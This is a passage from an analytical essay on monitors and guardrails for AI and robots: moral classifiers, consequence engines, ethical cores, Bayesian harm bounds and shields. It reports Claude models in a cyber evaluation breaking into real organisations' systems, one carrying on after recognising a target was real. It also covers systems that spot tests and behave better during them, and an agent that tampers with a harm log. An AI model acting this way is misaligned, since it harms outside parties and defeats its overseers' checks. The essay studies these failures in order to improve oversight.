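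A robot that checked its state once a second would raise about 864 false alarms a day. *TaFall* makes the same point about detecting falls at home, where a 2% false-alarm rate can mean dozens of needless alerts a day. A flag still raises the probability of a violation from 0.01% to about 1%. That may justify taking a second picture, but it is a poor reason to call a nurse away from a patient.

A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. If each check had 99% sensitivity and specificity, and the monitor raised a flag only when both agreed, about half the flags would be correct. But a laundry bag that looks like a person in one picture will probably look like a person in the next. A different kind of sensor, such as a pressure mat, is more likely to make different mistakes. It also matters that the monitor's errors are independent of the learned preference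 model's, since models with similar training can share errors.

### An artificial conscience for text games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of labelling errors fairly directly. It used 25 text adventure games, mostly from the 1980s, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Annotators spent six months working through more than 400,000 lines of source code to mark every morally significant event and grade its severity from 1 to 3, with trespassing graded 1, theft 2 and murder 3. The games' own scoring was a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert playthroughs were immoral.

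The researchers then added what they called an artificial conscience to a game-playing agent. At each turn, a language model proposes commands and the agent estimates Q(c, a), the future score it can expect from command a in context c. A classifier trained on everyday moral judgements gives the command an immorality score f(a), and the agent uses an adjusted value:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

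The last factor is 1 if the immorality score exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10, large enough to work as a ban. They also ran a version that used the annotators' labels instead of the classifier. The immorality figures below are the total severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others per episode, averaged over episodes.

| Source of labels | Immorality | Share of game completed |
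|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Human annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Blocking commands based on the classifier's labels reduced immorality by 39%, while using human labels reduced it by 96%. The paper's text gives 64% for the classifier, but its tables don't support that figure. Both versions blocked commands in the same way, so the difference comes from the labels. The classifier left in place about three-fifths of the immorality that the human labels removed.

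The classifier was not very good at telling immoral commands from innocent ones. Given one of each, it scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a threshold at which it would wrongly flag 10% of innocent commands. It also scored each command without the surrounding story, so a sentence such as "I take the lamp" would get the same score whether the lamp belonged to the player or to somebody else.

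Still, the yes-or-no threshold helped. When the researchers instead subtracted a penalty proportional to the raw score, immorality rose to 2.42 and the agent completed less of the game.

The near-perfect result for human labels should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers graded the agent against the same labels that steered it. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), crowdworkers judged the labelled situations in context and considered 81% of them morally significant. The agents also completed less than 4% of the games, so they encountered only a fraction of the games' situations.

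### Newer moral classifiers

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried a similar approach on MACHIAVELLI, a later collection of 134 annotated text games. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation and used it to adjust the choices of agents that had already learned to play. The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy and caught an average of 89.6% of the relevant cases.

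These figures don't show the effect of low base rates. The classifier for stealing caught 97.6% of thefts, but its F1 score, which combines the share of thefts caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 0.117. These two numbers imply that about 6% of its flags were correct. Combined with its overall accuracy of 91.6%, they also imply that only about 0.6% of the choices involved theft. A program that never flagged anything would therefore have been about 99.4% accurate while catching no thefts.

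Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because in these games they only make the agent more cautious. When the classifier for killing had full control over the agent's choices, killings fell from 162 to 50, on a scale where random play scores 100. Using human labels instead brought the figure down to 30. But a hospital would not keep a delivery robot that lost as much performance as these agents did. Under a classifier's full control, they earned about 12% of the available points, no more than random play, while the original agent earned nearly 30%.

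The evidence is mixed on whether large language models could replace these small classifiers. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompted large language models with BERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, and found that BERT did better overall. The prompted models were reasonably good at detecting that a text had moral content. They were much worse at identifying which value was at stake, and missed 58% to 90% of the cases that involved loyalty or sanctity.

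Results also depend heavily on the test. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 was 98.8% accurate on one set of moral questions but 67.4% accurate on ETHICS, the collection that supplied the training data for the 2021 artificial conscience. Guessing would score 50% on either. A hospital that read only the first result would badly overestimate its monitor's accuracy. On the ETHICS questions about virtue, all three models scored below the 88.3% that a program would get by always giving the most common answer.

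Most of these tests also don't check whether a model can pick out the morally relevant facts for itself, which is the step that matters most to a monitor. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that test stories usually leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" that signal the moral issue. In its first experiment, six language models and a group of lay people identified the morally relevant features of 12 published stories, and other people judged which answers were better. Four models did better than the lay people, and none did worse. The second experiment used 12 new stories, with the loaded language removed and irrelevant detail added. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the lay people, and none did better.

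This is suggestive, but 24 stories is a small sample, and Kilov and colleagues picked the best human answer to each. Professional philosophers also did no better than lay people in the second experiment, so the judges may not have been very sensitive to quality. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the hospital's problem is harder than either version of the test, because a camera picture comes with no story.

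Wording can also change a verdict when the facts stay the same. *Machine Ethics*, a set of course slides by Hendrycks, describes a model trained to score how pleasant a situation is. The model gives surgery with a 50% chance of success a score of −0.435, and surgery with a 50% chance of failure a score of −10.669. A monitor that flagged anything below −5 would flag only the second description.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses a more general version of this worry, which Haas and others call the facsimile problem. A model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, so acceptable answers on a test are weak evidence about its answers elsewhere. This matters even for a monitor that needs only correct labels, because a classifier that relies on wording may mislabel a situation when someone describes it differently.

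### Is there a right answer to test against?

All these accuracy figures are meaningful only if somebody knows the right answers. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark compares a system's outputs with a ground truth, so an ethical benchmark presupposes that there are moral facts and that we can know them. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. If there are no moral facts, the benchmark measures only agreement with the people who supplied the answers.

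LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people online whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Like norms learned by watching people, the survey responses are facts about people, and such facts don't establish what a car ought to do. LaCroix and Luccioni add that moral dilemmas make especially poor test questions because philosophers design them to expose tensions between theories.

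*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes getting round the problem by testing whether a model's moral judgements meet certain structural conditions before anyone decides what the right judgements are. This could expose an unstable classifier without anyone having to settle a moral dispute, but the hospital could not use it to determine whether a stable classifier was applying the right standard.

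The objection is much weaker against "a person has fallen" than against "this is unfair", because whether someone has fallen is an ordinary fact that a nurse can check. Designers can avoid much of the dispute by using factual labels and leaving the moral judgement to the norm, where people can read and debate it. If they need a label such as "disrespectful", they can test whether the classifier agrees with the hospital's own staff, provided they describe the result as agreement rather than moral accuracy. This is close to LaCroix and Luccioni's recommendation that researchers talk about values and state whose values they mean.

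However, their second argument applies even to plain facts. The real world produces many rare situations that no test set covers, and a mistake in one of them can do serious harm. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate in the hospital is below 1 in 10,000, the designers would need about 30,000 independent acceptable states without a false alarm. To be equally confident that sensitivity is above 99%, they would need about 300 falls without a miss. The home recordings in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* included nine visible falls, all staged.

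### Was the target in scope?

In a case from July 2026, the relevant label was whether a computer system was real or simulated, which sounds much simpler than any of these. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six test runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

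The relevant norm, "never attack a system outside the exercise", would be easy to write, but to apply it a monitor would need to know whether each target was in scope. The real organisations were not, but Anthropic reports that the models wrongly believed that everything they could reach was meant to be part of the exercise. The disclosure describes no separate component that checked scope, and the company had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring for these tests, so it would be misleading to call this a classifier error. The prompt also placed no limits on where the models could look, so they had to infer the scope from false information about their surroundings.

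The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Whether a system is real and whether it is in scope are therefore separate labels, and Opus 4.7 got the first right without correcting the second. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents, and it was still discussing an independent review when it published this account.

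The instructions may be more to blame than the models' perception. Chan's Associated Press report, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, quotes an outside commentator who says that a system left to decide how to reach a goal may do so in ways nobody intended. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. It also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, though the disclosure reports no test of this.

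Designers could take the scope label from a written list of permitted machines, as the hospital robot takes "in an emergency route" from a floor plan. The list would have to identify the machines exactly. In one of the tests, the fictional target had the same name as a real website's domain, so the wrong system would have matched a list of company names.

An exact list would also avoid most of the base-rate problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find the six, or about 1 in 23,500. A learned classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 1,410 runs along with the six.

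## Predicting harm before it happens

A monitor can label every fact correctly and still detect harm too late to prevent it. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs 1.5 metres to stop. If a patient steps out 1 metre ahead, a collision becomes unavoidable about a second before it happens, but the label "the robot has hit a person" applies only after it happens. During that second, the robot is only driving down a corridor, which no norm forbids.

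In simple cases, the designers can forbid a state that comes before the harm, such as "moving at full speed within 2 metres of a person". This rule relies on a prediction they made in advance, and it works because the robot's braking distance hardly changes. They can't do the same when the outcome depends on where other people are walking, on what the robot will have learned by next week, or on facts that nobody has established. The monitor then has to predict the outcome while the system is running and apply its norms to the predicted state.

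### Simulating every action

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings to test actions before the robot performs them. The engine repeats four steps every half-second.

1. Read the current position and heading of the robot and of everyone else nearby.
2. Simulate each candidate action for ten seconds ahead, including what the others will do in that time.
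3. Score the danger of each outcome, for the robot and for the others separately, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. Apply an ethical rule to the scores and pass the result to the robot's ordinary controller.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough for about 30 actions.

The paper illustrates the scoring with a robot and a person who are both near a hole in the ground.

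| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the action least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ, so the robot moves ahead and to the right, even though this means a low-speed collision.

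Robohub's *On internal models consequence engines and Popperian creatures* describes the consequence engine as a governor that inhibits bad actions but does not control the robot. That is accurate when a robot is avoiding a hole by itself, since it still has several safe routes. But when a person is in danger, the engine may inhibit all actions but one, which amounts to choosing the robot's action.

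Taken literally, the rule also does not account for how much the robot loses. The robot would destroy itself to reduce the person's danger from 10 to 9, and with 30 candidate actions, the person's scores will nearly always differ a little. In the experiments, Winfield and colleagues used a smoother version. They gave each action a score for bringing the robot closer to its goal, and applied a stronger score for approaching somebody in danger only when the danger was imminent.

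The test arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H, which stood in for a human, could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. When A was alone, it drove around the hole every time. In every run where H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path, and H's own collision avoidance turned H away from the hole.

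The researchers then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, A saved both robots in 3, only one in 16 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

In the failed run that the paper describes, the engine gave priority to neither H nor H2, so A tried to reach both and was too late for either. The successes came from noise in the robots' starting positions and times, which sometimes led the engine to detect danger to H or H2 first. A went to that robot and, if it still had time, went on to the other.

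Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but decided that such a rule needs ethical rather than engineering grounds. This seems too scrupulous, because a robot can toss a coin and stick to the result without answering the ethical question of whose life matters more. Almost any ethical theory would prefer saving one of two people to dithering between them.

The trials show that a cheap robot can predict harm quickly enough to prevent it, at least in an arena without the hard parts of recognition. An external camera system tracked every robot, a laptop ran the simulation, and the hole's position was programmed in advance. The simulation also had H moving in a straight line. H's real path was not quite straight, but the engine ran a new simulation every half-second, so its errors shrank as A came closer. A confused patient on a busy ward might turn round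 at the last moment, and ten seconds is a long way ahead to predict a person's movements. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, calls the robot "minimally ethical" and does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

Simulation also suits some norms better than others. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* points out that a robot can estimate consequences, so engineers can build one with consequentialist ethics much more easily than one that follows duties or has virtues. Simulation works well for the hospital's rule about exits because it can show whether the robot ends up blocking one. It works poorly for a rule against lying, since a lie may have no consequences that a physics simulator could represent.

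Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) developed the approach into an "ethical layer", a separate component on top of a robot's existing controller that predicts and evaluates the outcomes of its actions. They contrast this with earlier architectures, which relied on logic, and they knew of only two previous attempts to put even limited moral principles into a real robot. One later robot of this type watched a person reach for one of several response buttons and predicted whether she would earn a reward. If she was heading for the wrong button, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the right one; otherwise it did nothing. A component that predicts what will help somebody can also predict what will hurt them, which makes such a robot open to sabotage.

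### Testing a copy of the system

A consequence engine predicts an action's effects, but not which actions a learned policy will select after another month of training. In *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz proposed that an "ethical core" could reveal this by repeatedly testing the system while it runs.

The title refers to research on emergency buttons that a learning system has no incentive to disable. Arnold and Scheutz accept that such buttons may work as intended, but object that nobody has said when to press them. An operator who waits for the system to misbehave may already be too late to prevent the damage, and acting earlier requires some way to detect the coming violation.

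In their design, the AI system runs inside a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a complete computer. The core sits underneath, between the virtual machine and the hardware, where the system cannot inspect or alter it. It can intercept signals from the sensors and to the motors, but it needs no access to the system's inner workings. A test of the delivery robot would go like this:

1. At a random moment, the core adjusts a simulated hospital until it produces the same sensor readings as the real one.
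2. It saves an exact copy of the robot's software and starts the copy in the simulation. The original carries on with its round.
3. A scenario generator adds a moral problem with a known answer. For example, the copy has to wait for its next job and the nearest free space is in front of an emergency exit.
4. The core compares what the copy does with the answer.
5. If the copy passes, the core deletes it. If it fails, the core stops both the copy and the original, and a small shutdown program brings the real robot to a safe halt.

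Because the test runs on a copy, the real robot can still respond to patients meanwhile and keeps no memory of the test afterwards. It also can't learn which real action led to a shutdown, because the violation happened only in the simulation.

One of Arnold and Scheutz's examples is a rescue robot that earns rewards for reporting the locations of wounded people and learns that it can earn more by wounding the healthy people it meets. A consequence engine with the right rule might block an attack seconds before it happened. An ethical core might detect the same tendency in a simulated street before the robot had hurt anyone, and the robot would then be permanently withdrawn from service.

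Arnold and Scheutz only sketch this proposal and report no implementation. They would prefer to verify a system whose moral rules are explicit, and they offer the core for systems that nobody can verify. They also say that passing a test does not guarantee good behaviour.

False alarms would be a practical problem. If a sound robot wrongly failed 1% of its tests and the core ran one test an hour, the core would shut the robot down about every four days. The designers could require a second failure in a different scenario before stopping the original. This would be easy to do, because they can start any number of copies from the same saved state.

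### Recognising a test

The proposal assumes that the copy cannot tell the simulation from reality, which Arnold and Scheutz treat as essential. A copy that recognised the test could behave well until it was over, and the original, which presumably has the same ability, would stay in service.

Tests are less likely to reveal harmful behaviour if a system recognises them and behaves better as a result. Suppose a system would break a norm in 20% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of the tests, 20 tests have roughly a 99% chance of catching at least one violation. If it recognises 95% of them, each test has only a 1% chance of catching a violation, and the chance over 20 tests falls to roughly 18%.

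A system doesn't need much intelligence to recognize a test. Arnold and Scheutz themselves cite Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test from how the accelerator was applied and to pollute less until it ended. The cars needed only one reliable difference between testing and driving. An ethical core might create such a difference by posing too many dilemmas, since an ordinary night on a hospital ward contains very few.

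More recent evidence counts against the assumption for language models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to detect evaluations and adjust behaviour accordingly among the documented reasons for concern about current systems. It cites a 2025 paper by Abdelnabi and Salem on "test awareness" in reasoning models. This tendency, now usually called evaluation awareness, would defeat an ethical core.

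Researchers at LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, tested whether models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. They switched off some of a model's activations or added random noise to them while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence was affected. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have switched off activations during training, so a model might in principle be able to notice that it is being trained.

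That result is less of a threat to the ethical core than it may seem, because an exact copy has the same internals as the original and any clue would have to come from the simulated world. But it suggests that designers should not assume a model will fail to detect a difference just because they can't see how it would detect it.

Models also mistake real settings for simulations. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 believed the real internet was simulated and took the exercise as permission to attack, so its failure to recognize a real setting did not make it safer. An ethical core therefore needs scenarios in which the right action is the same whether or not the system believes they are real.

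The assumption is much more plausible for the delivery robot. Its policy was never trained on text about AI evaluations, and because the core deletes every copy, the original is never rewarded for behaving differently in a test. For a capable language model, a pass is weak evidence unless the designers have separately checked whether the model recognised the test.

### Setting a moral test and passing it

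Arnold and Scheutz also rely on the claim that a program can easily generate a moral problem together with its answer and check a proposed answer, but that working out the answer from perceptions alone is hard. They add that no amount of intelligence or computing power removes this asymmetry, so a system is very unlikely to be able to fake a solution.

Some problems are much easier to solve in one direction than in the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product takes ordinary computers far longer by every published method. Mathematicians believe this asymmetry is real because decades of attempts to find a fast method have failed. For moral problems, Arnold and Scheutz offer an analogy with cellular automata, in which very simple rules generate patterns that are hard or impossible to predict. They do not prove that moral scenarios resemble these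 patterns, and many clearly don't. For example, a robot deciding whether to park in front of an exit only needs to detect the exit.

Even if the claim were true, it would not separate good systems from bad ones. A dishonest system has to work out the right answer in order to fake it, and an honest system has to work out the same answer. If the two are equally able, either both can solve the problem or neither can. When neither can, the honest system also fails the test and is shut down for no good reason.

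A large and varied supply of scenarios can prevent a system from passing by rote. A system that has only memorised "do not park by the exit on ward 3" will fail when the generator moves the exit. The ethical core is therefore a reasonable test of whether a system can apply a norm and whether it has bad habits it does not try to hide. It gives little protection against a system that knows the norm and breaks it only when nobody is testing.

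### Bounding the probability of harm

A simulation is only as accurate as its model of the world, and designers often can't tell which of several models is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that keeps all the plausible models and rejects an action if the most pessimistic of them predicts too much harm. Probabilistic shields also block actions based on their risk, but designers need to know the true model in advance.

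The mathematics uses the following terms:

- H = 1 means that the action violates a given safety specification, which the paper calls "harm".
- x is the situation together with the proposed action.
- D is everything the system has observed so far.
- τ is a theory of how the world works, and τ* is the true one.
- P(τ) is the prior, the probability of a theory before any observations. P(τ | D) is the posterior, its probability afterwards.
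- δ is the chance of failure that the designers will tolerate.

To find the plausible theories, the guardrail ranks them all from the highest posterior to the lowest. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Call the resulting set C. If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every step and for every action:

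P(H = 1 | x, D, τ*) ≤ max over τ in C of P(H = 1 | x, D, τ)

The left side is the true probability of harm, which nobody knows. The right side is the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts, which a computer can in principle calculate. The proof depends on the true theory having generated the observations, which therefore rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the true theory remains in C, the maximum over C is at least as high as the true risk.

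Suppose the delivery robot is about to push through a swing door, which will hit anyone standing behind it. There are two theories. Under "quiet", somebody is behind the door 1% of the time, and under "busy", 10% of the time. The robot has found nobody in ten independent checks.

| | Quiet | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of ten empty checks | 90.4% | 34.9% |
| Posterior | 95.9% | 4.1% |
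| Predicted chance of harm | 1% | 10% |

The hospital permits any action with a risk of up to 2%. A guardrail that averaged the two theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, would calculate a risk of about 1.4% and allow the action. If the designers want the bound to hold with 95% probability even when "busy" is true, they need α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and they choose 0.004. The posterior of "busy" is 0.041, well above α, so the theory stays in C. The highest predicted risk is then 10%, and the guardrail rejects the action.

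The robot is stuck only until 35 checks in a row come up empty. The posterior of "busy" then drops just below 0.004, so the guardrail discards it and the estimate falls to 1%. If the corridor is in fact busy, the chance of such a run is about 2.5%, and the robot will then wrongly start pushing through the door. The 5% allowance covers this kind of error.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for a simpler rule, which uses the single theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. In the example, the product is 0.0096 for "quiet" and 0.0041 for "busy", so a system using this rule would estimate the risk at 1% and open the door. The rule is guaranteed to be safe only after enough independent observations, and the proof does not specify how many.

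The bound with the set C holds only if the true theory is among the candidates, which is a demanding condition. If somebody is behind the door 30% of the time at visiting hours, and no theory allows for visiting hours, the guarantee does not apply. Adding theories makes such an omission less likely, but it also makes the guardrail block actions more readily. With 1,000 equally probable theories, α would have to be below 0.00005, and a theory with a posterior of only 1 in 10,000 could block an action.

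In the paper's experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each setting. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but also earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that simply averaged the theories, and sometimes the agent both died more often and earned less. The theorem is sound, but in this small test the guardrail did not achieve a clearly better compromise between safety and usefulness.

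Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk, as with the threshold for handing over medicine. One guardrail in the experiment had the unfair advantage of using the true theory, but many agents still died when it allowed a 10% risk per action. A constant 10% risk per turn gives a 93% chance of death over the game's 25 turns.

The specification of harm can be wrong in a way that no amount of data reveals. Two theories might agree on everything except the meaning of H, which is "harm has occurred" in one and "the log has recorded harm" in the other. As long as the log works, both theories fit the observations equally well. An agent might then tamper with the log instead of avoiding harm. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the log first fails. If the correct theory counts tampering as a harm, the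 guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. But someone must have included that theory, and the bound can't show whether the hospital has specified the right harms.

### LawZero's disinterested predictor

No computer can calculate these posteriors exactly for a realistic set of theories, so a working guardrail would need a neural network to estimate them. The 2024 paper lists this among its open problems, along with how to make sure that the agent has not learned to exploit the network's errors. The network could also have goals of its own and might underestimate a risk to further them.

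LawZero's "Scientist AI" is an attempt to remove this last danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main design choices. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Second, training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

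The accompanying July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines a new guardrail rule. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates two probabilities of harm, one if it releases the answer and one if it withholds it. It converts both to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

This measures the harm that an answer adds, so the system isn't blamed for dangers that exist anyway. But a small increase in probability can be a large increase in log-odds when the initial risk is low. Raising a risk from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds about 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second, even though the second raises the probability of harm by a hundred times as much. Designers who adopt the rule would probably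 also want to limit the absolute increase.

The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. For example, the hospital has a duty to report a fall, so a system that withholds the report does harm.

In one respect the new rule is less cautious than the bound of 2024. It uses a single estimate that averages over hypotheses, which in the example of the swing door would have let the robot through. The 2026 paper relies on a conservative threshold to make up for errors in the estimate, and its guarantee concerns something else, namely the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

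P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Untrained, randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

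The result depends on the two numbers being multiplied, and the paper acknowledges that neither can be computed directly in practice. It argues that R_shell is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a chatbot can harm 100 users over 100 conversational turns each only if the guardrail misjudges all 10,000 turns. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

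Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. That caveat matters more than the figure, because a predictor that fails to recognise one style of manipulation may misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. Making all 10,000 mistakes could then be about as likely as making a given one. The argument that training does not select for dangerous predictors is more persuasive, because it does not require errors to be independent.

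The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures danger against what the data support, not the truth. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

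LawZero intends to use the predictor to block harmful actions by other companies' AI agents. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio told *The Guardian* that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A monitor that capable is far harder to verify than a small set of written rules, and it is also expensive. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that part of the C$300 million will pay for the computing power that LawZero says it needs to pursue its research at scale.

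## Blocking, replacing or stopping: what happens after a flag

LawZero's guardrail vetoes a dangerous answer by withholding it. A monitor can also replace the planned action with another, alert a person or shut the system down. The hospital robot could use any of these responses, but each works only under certain conditions and can do harm in its own way.

| Response | What happens | What it needs | How it can do harm |
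|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The monitor blocks the action and the policy picks another | A flag before the action starts, and an acceptable action left over | The robot may not enter a room, so it waits in the doorway |
| Substitute | The monitor carries out a different action | A model that shows the substitute is safer | The robot turns away from a porter and hits a patient |
| Alert | A person decides | Someone free to answer, and time to wait | The robot waits at the exit while the nurse is busy |
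| Shutdown | The whole system stops | A state in which stopping is harmless | The robot halts in an emergency route and nobody can move it |

Most of these harms arise because preventing a robot from acting leaves it in a state that may itself violate a norm. For example, if the monitor lets a robot start across an emergency route and then vetoes the last metre, the robot is left blocking the route.

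### The ethical governor

The best-known ethical veto, the ethical governor, was designed for armed robots. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described it with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which reduces the steam supply when the engine runs too fast. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

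The governor's constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement for a particular mission. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on damaging a protected cultural site. Others are obligations to use force when the mission calls for it. The governor permits an attack only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

If an attack passes this test, the program then checks proportionality, the principle that harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. It tries different combinations of weapon, aiming pattern and firing position, and estimates the effect of each on the target and the harm to nearby people and buildings. A more important target can justify more collateral damage, but the program looks for an acceptable combination that does little. If no combination is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack.

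When no permitted attack remains, the weapon does not fire and the aircraft flies on. The design is simple because holding fire is always possible and the governor never treats it as a violation, so there is always an unflagged option. The drawback is that the governor can't flag inaction, even if holding fire allows a massacre.

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, based on a real incident, the governor blocked an attack on insurgents because they had gathered in a cemetery. Other scenarios tested how it chose weapons when civilian buildings were nearby. The simulation supplied the morally relevant facts, including who the people were and which sites were protected. The demonstrations therefore showed that the governor could apply its constraints to a few prepared cases. They did not test whether an aircraft could tell an insurgent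 from a mourner, or how often the governor would be wrong over many missions.

### How to compute a shield

The delivery robot has no safe default like holding fire, because standing still can be the wrong thing to do. Its monitor has to look beyond the next step to make sure that an acceptable action will always be available. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, while nothing is wrong yet.

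In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) worked out how to do this automatically. A shield is a monitor that a program computes in four steps from a formal rule and a model of the environment.

1. Abstract the environment. The designers choose the few facts that matter to the rule and describe every way in which these facts can change. They can leave out the probabilities and everything else about the world.
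2. Combine the model with the rule. The program pairs each state of the environment with whatever the rule needs to remember, such as how long the robot has stood in one place.
3. Find the states from which the system can always avoid a violation. The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. It removes every state from which the environment can force a violation, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
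4. Permit an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states, whatever the environment does next.

In an example small enough to work easily by hand, a corridor has four squares in a row, with an emergency door after square 4 and an alcove beside square 3. The robot sometimes has to restock a cupboard in square 4, but it cannot open the door. At any time, staff may bring a bed into square 1 and push it along the corridor and out through the door. In each step, the robot first stays or moves to a neighbouring square, and then the bed stays or advances by one square. There is only one bed, and it never goes backwards. The rule is that the robot and the bed must never be in the same square.

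| Position of bed | Robot in 1 | Robot in 2 | Robot in 3 | Robot in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet in corridor | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| In 1 | Collision | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| In 2 | Safe | Collision | Safe | Removed in round 2 |
| In 3 | Safe | Safe | Collision | Removed in round 1 |
| In 4 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Collision |

The robot is safe in the alcove wherever the bed is. In round 1, the program removes the state with the robot in 4 and the bed in 3, because the bed may hit the robot if it stays, and the robot hits the bed if it moves back to 3.

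In round 2, the program removes the state with the robot in square 4 and the bed in square 2. If the robot stays, the bed may advance to square 3, which produces the state that round 1 removed. If the robot moves to square 3, the bed may move there too.

Round 3 removes nothing. When the bed is in 1, a robot in 4 can still move to 3. Even if the bed then advances to 2, the robot can step into the alcove before the bed moves again.

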